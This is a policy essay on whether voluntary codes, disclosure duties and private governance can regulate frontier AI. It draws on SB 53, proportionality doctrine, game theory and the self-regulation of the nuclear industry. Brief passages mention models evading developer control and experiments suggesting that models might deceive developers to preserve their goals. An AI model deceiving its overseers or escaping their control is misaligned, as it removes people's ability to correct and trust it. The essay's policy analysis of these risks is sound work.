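# Whether voluntary codes and other light-touch instruments can regulate frontier AI adequately

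## What light-touch regulation of frontier AI means

Light-touch regulation steers firms without detailed binding rules or licences. A government may publish guidance, agree a code of conduct with an industry, ask to test a product before its release, or require firms to disclose their practices without prescribing what those practices should be. Much of the policy on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models has taken this form since 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists among its voluntary parts the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct, a Canadian code and companies' promises at a summit in Seoul. The question is whether such measures are enough for products that could, in the worst case, contribute to deaths on a large scale.

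### The models, their developers and the feared harms

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because a better one appears. The paper excluded narrow systems, however powerful, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

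A legal definition of frontier AI must be measurable, so *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses computing power. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The legislators expected these thresholds to become outdated, so from January 2027 a state department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions.

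Other jurisdictions define the category differently. The EU's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order used "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that these terms are not synonyms, although they all address the same problem.

According to the UK paper, a small number of well-resourced organisations develop the best models, while a larger number of smaller companies build products on top of them. The number of companies with safety frameworks gives a rough count of the developers. These frameworks are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number of companies with one at 12 or more, over twice as many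 as at the start of that year. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the developers with new or fuller frameworks. With so few firms, a government can negotiate with each one individually, but if one doesn't take part, it leaves a large gap.

Regulators of frontier AI worry about misuse, where someone uses a model to build a weapon or to break into computer systems. They also worry about models that act outside the scope their developers authorised. SB 53 covers both in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

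- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. It covers models that developers use only internally, since a model may evade oversight before any customer has seen it. The threshold for "catastrophic" is a political judgement, and it changed during drafting. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that set it at 100 deaths.

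### The proportionality principle

The preference for light instruments rests on the proportionality principle, the rule that regulation should be no more burdensome than its aim requires. European judges applied the principle before it was written into the treaties. In a paper for a European Central Bank symposium (2021), the President of the EU's Court of Justice cited judgments of 1956 and 1970 in his account of its development. The principle is now in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the content and form of EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties".

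The courts have divided proportionality into three requirements. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality*, a measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be necessary, and its burdens must not be excessive in relation to that aim. The necessity requirement supports light-touch regulation because an authority with several appropriate measures available must use the least onerous. This applies only to measures that would work, so a code that fails to reduce the risk can't be justified on the grounds that it is less onerous.

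In Britain the principle grew out of administration. The Better Regulation Task Force's *Principles of Good Regulation* came from an independent body that the government set up in 1997 to advise it on regulation. A minister told the House of Commons, as Hansard (1998) records, that the task force had published the principles that January. There are five:

- Proportionality: regulators intervene only when necessary, with remedies that fit the risk and at the lowest cost.
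- Accountability: they justify their decisions and face public scrutiny.
- Consistency: rules fit together, and regulators apply them fairly.
- Transparency: regulators are open and keep rules simple.
- Targeting: rules aim at the problem and keep side effects small.

The task force wanted officials to consider every option, starting with doing nothing, before using prescriptive rules. It thought such rules become outdated quickly where technology moves fast. But it also wanted regulators to make the consequences of non-compliance clear, and held that regulation must be practical to enforce. The five principles therefore do not always support light rules.

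Later governments turned the advice into procedure. Under the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), departments may regulate only where the alternatives would miss the policy aim or achieve it at disproportionate cost. They must consider a standard list of alternatives: economic incentives, self-regulation, co-regulation, information and guidance, codes of conduct, and standards and accreditation. They also need evidence that the risk of not regulating is "credible and real", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule. More use of alternatives is still the first objective on the government's web page for the framework, last revised in September 2025. In the same month, the Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent scrutiny body, reminded departments in *RPC Case Histories* (2025) that it expects to see non-regulatory options in their assessments.

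It is less certain that alternatives to regulation work well than their place in the procedure suggests. The National Audit Office's *Using alternatives to regulation to achieve policy objectives* (2014), a study by Britain's public spending watchdog, found that government had done little to assess whether its alternatives succeeded. Few of the policy officials the auditors met knew what an "alternative" was. Departments also had a bureaucratic reason to choose alternatives, which were exempt from independent scrutiny and from the rule that each pound of new regulatory cost to business required two pounds of savings. The auditors added that alternatives may be less suitable for serious concerns, such as an outbreak of BSE ("mad cow disease").

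### From guidance to licences

The instruments form a range, and each step up it gives the state a firmer hold on the firm.

| Instrument | What it asks of a firm | What binds the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Information and guidance | To consider official advice | Its own interest |
| Self-regulation | To follow rules that firms write, apply and check themselves | Its own word, and pressure from peers and customers |
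| Voluntary code agreed with government | To keep written promises | Reputation, and the prospect of a law if the promises fail |
| Testing agreement | To give a government body access to a model | The terms of an agreement that it was free to refuse |
| Disclosure duty | To publish or report stated facts | A statute, which may leave the underlying conduct to the firm |
| Co-regulation | To meet a legal duty, usually by following a code | The statute behind the code |
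| Mandatory audit | To let an independent body check its conduct against a stated standard | A statute, and the auditor's findings |
| Licensing | To obtain permission before it develops or sells a product | The state's power to refuse or withdraw permission |

The order is approximate, because a disclosure duty backed by a large fine can burden a company more than a loosely worded code under a statute does.

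Self-regulation and co-regulation are easy to confuse because both may involve a code that industry helped to write. In self-regulation, as the National Audit Office defines it, the industry alone monitors and enforces compliance, either directly or through bodies it sets up. This may make the rules better informed and cheaper to run, but the rules may also come to serve the industry, for instance by keeping newcomers out, and sanctions may be weak. Co-regulation explicitly involves the government. The National Audit Office applies the term to any scheme in which officials help to shape a code or accredit those who enforce it. For frontier AI, a narrower sense is more useful, in which a statute sets the duty and a code, often drafted with industry, describes how to meet it. Even a formally optional code may carry force. The National Audit Office observed that official guidance on broad legal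 goals affects businesses in the same way as a rule once courts use it to judge liability.

A statutory backstop is a binding law, already in force or credibly threatened, that applies if a voluntary arrangement fails. British pubs are an example. Many publicans rent from companies that oblige them to buy some of their beer from a particular brewery, and organisations for both sides drew up a code with the brewers to govern the relationship. Parliamentary committees kept finding problems. In a 2013 consultation, the government acknowledged progress but judged it insufficient, and in June 2014 ministers announced plans for a statutory code with an independent adjudicator. The National Audit Office also noted a drawback of backstops, which is that a scheme can look like regulation through the back door if businesses believe that a law will follow unless they join.

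The word "voluntary" is also ambiguous. It can describe joining a scheme, complying with it, or submitting to checks, and a scheme may be voluntary in only one of these respects. Egg producers in Britain need not join the Lion Quality scheme, but those that do must follow a code on vaccination and other safety measures, and independent certification bodies audit them. Similarly, food manufacturers can choose whether to use "traffic light" labels, but must follow the standard format if they do.

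Some frontier AI rules are only partly light-touch. Executive Order 14409, which the US administration issued in June 2026, invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the order as expressly ruling out mandatory licensing. Companies can decline to take part, but the government assesses the models of those that do. SB 53 is mandatory for large frontier developers and requires them to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but they choose their own risk thresholds. They must also describe their approach to third-party assessment and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

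### When an instrument is adequate

Wang and colleagues list the ways a voluntary measure can fail. A company may decline to take part, or claim to take part and change nothing. It may carry out only some of the recommendations, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. It faces no penalty in any of these cases. An adequate instrument prevents these failures by covering the firms that matter, setting specific commitments, and ensuring that breaches are noticed and have consequences.

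Whether a voluntary code covers enough of frontier AI depends on which developers have not signed it. About 85 per cent of British eggs came under the Lion scheme when the auditors wrote, and they reasonably counted that a success, because eggs from outside the scheme do not make those within it less safe. But a single frontier AI incident can be catastrophic, so a code signed by nine developers out of ten may do little good if the tenth has the most dangerous model and the weakest safeguards.

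A commitment is specific if an outsider could tell whether the firm had kept it. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 White House commitments were often too vague for that, and they recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show it had been met. They also want commitments to suit the firm's business, since a commitment to protect a model's internal parameters means little from a company that mostly does not develop models. The Future of Life Institute similarly criticizes safety frameworks, some of which lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who has the authority to decide.

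Outsiders struggle to tell when an AI developer has breached a code, because the developer holds most of the evidence. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the report's 2026 edition, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary and that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves afterwards. Outsiders therefore depend on ways of getting information from inside the firm, such as external audits, a duty to report incidents, or legal protection for employees who speak up.

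Breaching a code can have consequences other than a fine. The Better Regulation Task Force cited Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, a self-regulatory body with so much influence over the printed press that an advertiser could find nowhere to run an advertisement the authority had not approved. Buyers can have a similar effect. Liu describes how a voluntary 2014 cybersecurity framework gained force in the United States once federal agencies that neglected it risked their technology budgets, then spread to private firms through government contracts. Executive Order 14409 has no such means of enforcement yet, and according to Liu, only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow it.

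A code could meet all of these conditions, and so bind firms to their promises, even if those promises are too weak. How much a code should require depends on the size of the risk and on how sure anyone can be about it.

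## Whether light rules are proportionate to the risks of frontier AI

Judges use the proportionality test to review what a government has already done, but officials can also apply it to a measure before they adopt it. The UK version comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), and the UK Supreme Court has since repeated it in a sanctions case. The court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved it, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance overall. EU law follows much the same sequence. For frontier AI, most of the disagreement is about the last two questions.

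### The four steps applied to frontier AI

Few people dispute that free societies have a legitimate interest in constraining catastrophic misuse of new AI capabilities. Even Ball (2025), who opposes a central AI regulator, accepts this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) defines a suitable measure as one that reaches a minimum level of effectiveness and that regulators apply consistently. Its lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper is about the EU duty on developers to evaluate their most advanced models. If every new model already passes a test, a regulator learns little from the results, and a rule requiring that test would be hard to defend. Voluntary codes can also be unsuitable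 if they leave out the most dangerous developer or contain few commitments that anyone can check.

The case for light instruments is strongest at the necessity step of the proportionality test. EU law asks whether a less onerous measure would be equally effective. Lord Reed's looser British test in *Bank Mellat*, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), asks whether a less intrusive measure could be used "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. A voluntary code that works nearly as well as a statute could therefore make the statute unnecessary under the British test but not under the EU one, although the statute might still fail in the EU when its benefits are weighed against its burdens. Where the possible harm is very large, a code that works nearly as well as a statute may still leave many more expected deaths.

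Under either wording, the comparison is between the statute and what a lighter instrument already achieves. Comparing the statute with a world of no safeguards would credit it with precautions that firms take anyway. American regulatory analysts call the proper point of comparison the baseline, which the Mercatus Center defines as the likely state of the world without federal intervention, now and in the future. Many frontier developers already have safety frameworks, so a law requiring them would deserve little credit for those. It could make developers without a framework adopt one, and stop the others from dropping theirs under competitive pressure. The second benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how long firms would keep unenforceable promises.

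The costs of a statute should likewise include only what it adds to existing practice. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities pays for those tests with or without a statute, so the statute adds only the cost of further reporting, inspection and delay.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the balancing step with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the code segments that contain the flaws, and it costs little to run. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but an evaluator has to set up several systems. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive. All three pass the necessity step because each can provide information that neither of the others could provide more cheaply. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator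 might require HonestCyberEval first, and the other two if signs of higher risk appear.

Trying a voluntary code first and passing a statute if it fails is only partly analogous to testing a model in stages. A model that can't exploit a flaw even when someone points to it is unlikely to manage under real conditions, so failure on this easier test is reassuring. A year without reported problems under a voluntary code is less reassuring, because outsiders would see the same thing if developers had stopped looking for problems.

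### A break-even calculation

An invented example puts the balancing step into numbers. Suppose that new rules cost each of five frontier developers $20 million a year, or $100 million in total. That is also the yearly effect at which a US rule counts as "economically significant" and needs a full impact analysis, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers to common questions on the US Department of Transportation's website. The rules break even when the harm they can be expected to prevent in a year equals their cost:

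cut in yearly probability × size of the harm = yearly cost

| Size of the harm | Yearly cost of the rules | Cut in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.1 percentage points |

The smallest harm in the table equals the property damage at which California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic. For the rules to break even by preventing that harm alone, its risk would have to be at least 10 per cent a year to begin with. For a $100 billion harm, they would break even by reducing the annual risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

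Whether the rules can break even depends on how likely the harm is without them. If its probability is 1 per cent a year, the rules must remove a tenth of the risk, which seems achievable. At 0.2 per cent they must remove half, and at 0.05 per cent they wouldn't break even if they removed all of it.

Suppose the five firms already spend $15 million each on the same precautions because they signed a code. The statute then adds $25 million a year in total, and it breaks even if it cuts the probability of the $100 billion harm by a further 0.025 percentage points. That is a smaller cut than the statute would need without the code, but the firms may already have made the easiest reductions.

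Nobody can measure these probabilities well. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no frontier model has caused a $100 billion loss, so analysts have no comparable records. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that there is considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to measure frontier risks and when they will arise. They give the example of early experiments suggesting that sophisticated models might deceive their developers to avoid losing their initial goals. Researchers dispute whether the results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Even with a good test of what a model can do, an analyst has to guess how many people would misuse it and whether other defences would stop them.

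The example also leaves out some costs, such as delays to useful products, and converts deaths and injuries into dollars. Two careful analysts could agree on every figure except the probability and reach opposite conclusions. The result may then depend on who has the burden of proof. British procedure puts it on whoever wants a rule. EU law also contains the precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues think gives considerable weight to further testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

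### The case for starting light

Statutes take a long time to pass and may soon be out of date. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) describes the US Congress as slow and factional, and argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to interpret and enforce the law. He writes that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline", a passage that City Journal, a free-market magazine, quotes with approval.

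Gavoor favours self-regulatory organisations that issue enforceable rules, conduct audits and punish breaches by restricting membership, certification or access to markets. Federal agencies could strengthen these organisations by tying government purchases to their standards, and Congress could later write the rules into law. He sees antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves, as the main legal obstacle.

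A supporter of binding rules can accept most of this and still want a statute, because a statute can set a general duty and leave the technical details to a body that revises them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Frontier developers would have to join the proposed body. The supervising agency could request a rule on a topic by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. The fact that statutes go out of date quickly is therefore a good reason to keep technical detail out of them, but a weaker reason to make the underlying duty voluntary.

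Officials also know less than developers do. An article in Lawfare points out that details of training data and safety evaluations are either proprietary or known only to insiders, and that government hiring and pay rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Ball gives the example of the bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips, which has old computer systems and too little money even though both parties often support the controls. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired able experts. Light-touch regulation is partly responsible for the knowledge gap, since a developer with no duty to report can keep what it knows to itself.

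Early rules may also entrench large firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), the legal fees for something as small as updating a privacy policy can take about ten per cent of a startup's monthly budget. Such costs matter for laws that cover the whole AI industry, but much less at the frontier, where Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

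Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve particular interests, is a more serious worry for frontier rules. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out rivals. He worries more about lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose work AI might replace. They could press a central regulator to slow the technology down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review AI outputs that compete with their work. But a private standards body is also open to capture, and voters have less control over it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that legislatures lack technical knowledge but argue that relying too much on self-regulation leaves AI producers unaccountable to democratic demands.

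Codes let firms try out a practice before a legislature makes it compulsory. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later built on them. He contrasts aviation with American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects. For similar reasons, Mueller and Yoo (2026) consider voluntary technical standards the most promising "second-best" approach where ideal governance is out of reach.

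Existing law also applies during these experiments. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 statute on automated calls. A voluntary practice can also acquire legal force, because if it becomes common among developers, a court may treat it as part of reasonable care and find a firm negligent for not following it. The main weakness of the argument from experiment is that someone has to check the results, and the National Audit Office found that British departments had done little to evaluate their own alternatives to regulation.

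### Ball's proposal for private governance

Ball's proposal tries to keep these advantages while giving firms a reason to accept outside checks. He drew on Hadfield and Clark, who would have governments require firms to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators. In Ball's version, firms can choose whether to take part:

1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
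2. A developer that opts in chooses one of these regulators, which sets safety and security standards, certifies the developer and audits it once a year.
3. In exchange, the developer receives a safe harbour, meaning legal protection, from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if its conduct is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private regulator withdraws it for non-compliance.
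5. The commission audits the private regulators too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Joining is voluntary, as with Britain's Lion scheme for eggs, but developers that join must follow the rules. Ball wants several private regulators so that they compete on cost and try different methods. Developers might then choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that when the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer under that regulator loses its protection, so a careful firm has reason to avoid a lax regulator. He admits that revocation is a blunt instrument. The commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified most of the industry.

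The scheme also depends on how much firms fear lawsuits. A developer that expects to win its cases or settle them cheaply gains little from a safe harbour and may stay out. When a developer does join, victims lose a claim they might otherwise have had. A critique in The Dispatch objects that private governance moves the important work away from established legal institutions and reduces them to a backstop. Ball replies that tort law does this work badly, because juries award very different sums for similar harms and only about half of the compensation reaches the victims. He would also accept narrower protection, such as a safe harbour that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise, or the protection could end. For catastrophic risks, ending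 it seems better, because a full safe harbour would remove the threat of a lawsuit where the harm to others is greatest.

### The case against waiting

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) was an early statement of the concern with public safety, and Ball cites it for further reasons to focus policy on the frontier. Critics of a light touch stress that some harms are irreversible. Wildeford recalls the 1911 collapse of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Societies often learn to regulate from such failures, but they have to survive them first. Some decisions by developers are also hard to undo. Ball notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, malicious users can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power.

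Defenders of a light touch reply that overregulation does harm too. Wildeford suggests that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers, and that strict standards have held them back. If so, those standards have led to avoidable deaths. Still, because a legislature can repeal a bad law but nobody can recall every copy of a model, there is a case for early rules on harms from which society might not recover. That case does not extend to the many lesser problems that AI laws address.

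Another objection is that firms bear only part of the losses they risk causing. In the break-even example, the developer pays the full $20 million for its precautions, while most of the $100 billion harm would fall on other people. It therefore has reason to spend too little even if it estimates the risk correctly. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, leaving the police to respond to each case while the developer faces few consequences. He calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave this burden entirely to the government and the taxpayer.

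The usual reply is that lawsuits and reputation already make firms careful. Ball agrees about reputation, since developers need the trust of corporate customers, but he does not want them held liable for everything users do. He argues that electricity and telephone companies are liable for their own negligence but not for crimes customers commit over their networks. The comparison is less convincing where a developer can foresee and screen for a specific misuse, such as seeking help with a biological weapon, because an electricity company has no similar way to tell what its customers are doing.

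Waiting for evidence may also mean waiting until harm occurs. Kolt (2024) observes that new AI capabilities can emerge without warning and that harms can occur suddenly and in surprising contexts. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into law, and Wildeford doubts that there will be as much time with AI. Skladany writes in *Adaptive AI Laws* that laws passed too early may discourage discovery, while those passed too late may follow serious harm and face a new class of billionaires able to capture the regulators.

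Voluntary measures could prolong the wait for binding rules. Gavoor is quoted in City Journal as saying that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside regulation, and that companies regulate themselves partly for this reason. He sees this as an incentive to do it well. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, published by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, treats the same effect as a danger, because self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules and give an appearance of accountability without the substance. Which view is right depends on whether the self-regulation works, and legislators may be unable to tell.

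Even without a statute that sets general rules, firms may face sudden, improvised restrictions. Thomas describes how, after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

Defenders of a light touch can still object that a legislature acting without evidence may regulate the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer this by arguing that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to gather evidence, so that the public and policymakers can understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge. A duty to disclose test results and incidents would usually cost far less than a licensing system, and the information would improve the estimates used in the break-even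 calculation. Such a duty can therefore be proportionate while the case for licensing is still uncertain. There is also good reason to make it binding, since the firms with the worst results have the most to gain from keeping them private.

### Choosing which firms to cover

A demanding rule can be proportionate if it applies only to the few firms that create the risk. The law must then set criteria for identifying those firms, and each of the usual ones is only a proxy for danger.

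| Trigger | What it tracks | What it misses | What it may cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing power used to train a model | Smaller models that gain dangerous capabilities by other means | Ordinary models, as computing becomes cheaper |
| Revenue | A firm's sales, and roughly its ability to pay for compliance | Well-funded developers that sell little | Large firms whose models are not very capable |
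| Spending on AI research or computing | The scale of a firm's AI development | Newcomers that build capable models cheaply | Low-risk work at large developers |

Thomas would start with a compute threshold because governments can use one immediately and only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations. But Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly such a threshold can stop tracking capability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same figure. Critics complained that it would cover more models as computing costs fell, so legislators added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power after a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly would have fallen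 below the threshold.

It is also unclear what should count as training compute. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or use a model to help find a more efficient design for a successor that takes much less computing power to train. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing power in each case, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that different states could give different answers. Firms could also plan their training to stay just below the threshold.

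Revenue is easier to check, and it protects small companies from costs they can't afford. This fits Mougan and colleagues' view that regulators should weigh a burden against the firm's size and capacity. However, revenue is a poor measure of what a firm's models can do. A new developer could raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it had many customers. California's heaviest duties apply only to firms that meet both a revenue test and a compute test, which spares large firms without frontier models but still leaves out such a newcomer. Thomas would include startups that develop frontier models, partly so that they have a voice in the rules. He thinks taking part would cost them little compared with the computing power they need.

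Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the firm, such as its total annual spending on AI research and development or on computing. The rules could then cover all of the firm's models, including those it uses only internally. They could also cover practices that no test of a single model would reveal, such as how the firm protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage safety systems. This trigger would still miss a small team that reached the same capabilities cheaply, and Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. A firm-based rule might therefore give governments only a short time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads beyond the firms it covers.

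A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the aim, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulation also has to help society detect those capabilities. Thomas proposes starting with the compute threshold and replacing it with a capability test as testing improves. In the meantime, the government could designate individual firms that had plainly structured themselves to escape the rules. He would give control of the threshold to the supervising agency rather than the industry body, because established developers would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage.

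## When voluntary codes have worked in other industries

A company can sign a safety code in good faith and still break it, because it pays for its own precautions in full while its competitors share the benefit of a safer and more trusted industry. American nuclear operators, American chemical manufacturers and European carmakers all faced this problem, with very different results.

### A game with two firms

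Suppose developers A and B have both signed a code that requires them to test each new model for several months before release. The table gives invented yearly profits, in tens of millions of dollars.

| | B keeps the code | B breaks the code |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the code | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| A breaks the code | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A firm that breaks the code alone earns 12 because it saves the cost of testing and reaches customers first. Its rival pays for the tests, loses sales to it, and earns only 4. If both break the code, neither gains an advantage, and both lose business when accidents put customers off.

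If B keeps the code, A earns 12 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If B breaks the code, A earns 6 by breaking it too and 4 by keeping it. So A gains 2 from breaking the code whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both companies signed the code in good faith. A's managers may have cut the tests short a year later because they expected B to do the same.

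An expected penalty of 3 for breaking the code reverses the result. A would then earn 9 instead of 10 by breaking the code if B kept it, and 3 instead of 4 if B broke it too. Any expected penalty above 2 would have this effect. The expected penalty is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a loss of 10 with a 30 per cent chance of detection counts as 3, as does a loss of 30 with a 10 per cent chance. If nobody checks, the chance is close to zero and even a severe penalty hardly matters. The loss could be a fine, whose right size depends on what a firm gains from breaking the code, but it could also be a higher insurance premium or the end of a chief executive's career.

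Firms that deal with each other year after year might keep a code without an outside penalty. Suppose each of two firms keeps the code until it sees the other break it, and then abandons it for good. A firm that breaks the code gains 2 that year and loses 4 in every later year, because it then earns 6 instead of 10. Let d be what a dollar earned a year from now is worth to the firm today. The later losses are worth 4d/(1 − d) today, which is more than 2 whenever d is above one third. Most firms value next year's dollar at more than that, so on this reasoning they would keep the code.

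But the calculation assumes that the rival notices a breach within a year. If the rival takes five years to notice, the first firm collects the extra 2 five times, and d has to be above about 0.8 to deter the breach. A firm that expects the next two years to decide who dominates its market may not be that patient. This kind of retaliation also harms the public, since the rival punishes the first firm by dropping its own precautions.

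Codes with many members have further problems. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Adverse selection means that poor performers join to hide their record behind the membership. Moral hazard arises when members put in less effort because nobody can see what they do. Free riders leave the work to others but still benefit from the industry's better reputation. Nash, in a chapter on trade association codes published by the US National Academies, adds that firms can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining.

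King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), summarise why some scholars think firms can overcome these problems without formal penalties. Executives dislike admitting poor results to their peers, so embarrassment works like a penalty. Membership may also change what managers consider normal, so that they no longer want to break the code. And members can teach each other cheaper ways to comply, which reduces the gain from breaking it.

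### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards, but it did not think that complying with regulations would be enough, so it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and which has no legal authority over them. Its directors are mainly the utilities' own chief executives.

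INPO's most important work is inspection. Around 2010 it inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked for other utilities and joined for that inspection only. The team studied plant data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and assessed how operators handled simulator exercises. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (operational problems serious enough for a shutdown).

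Once a year, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The others had good reason to care about the answer, because the American nuclear industry had stopped expanding after Three Mile Island, and another accident could hurt them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of this period, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

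Poor grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had another source of equally good oversight, and none did. In terms of the two-firm game, the insurer imposed part of the expected penalty. It also kept every operator in the scheme.

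The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately, so INPO arranged more inspections and meetings and wrote to the company about its concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

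INPO's criticism mattered at Peach Bottom partly because the NRC could close the plant. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also point out that few companies were involved and that regulation had reduced competition between the utilities. An operator that spent heavily on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to one that didn't.

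A regulator with such a partner may stop doing its own work. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back its special inspections of plant management, from ten the year before, because INPO was making similar ones.

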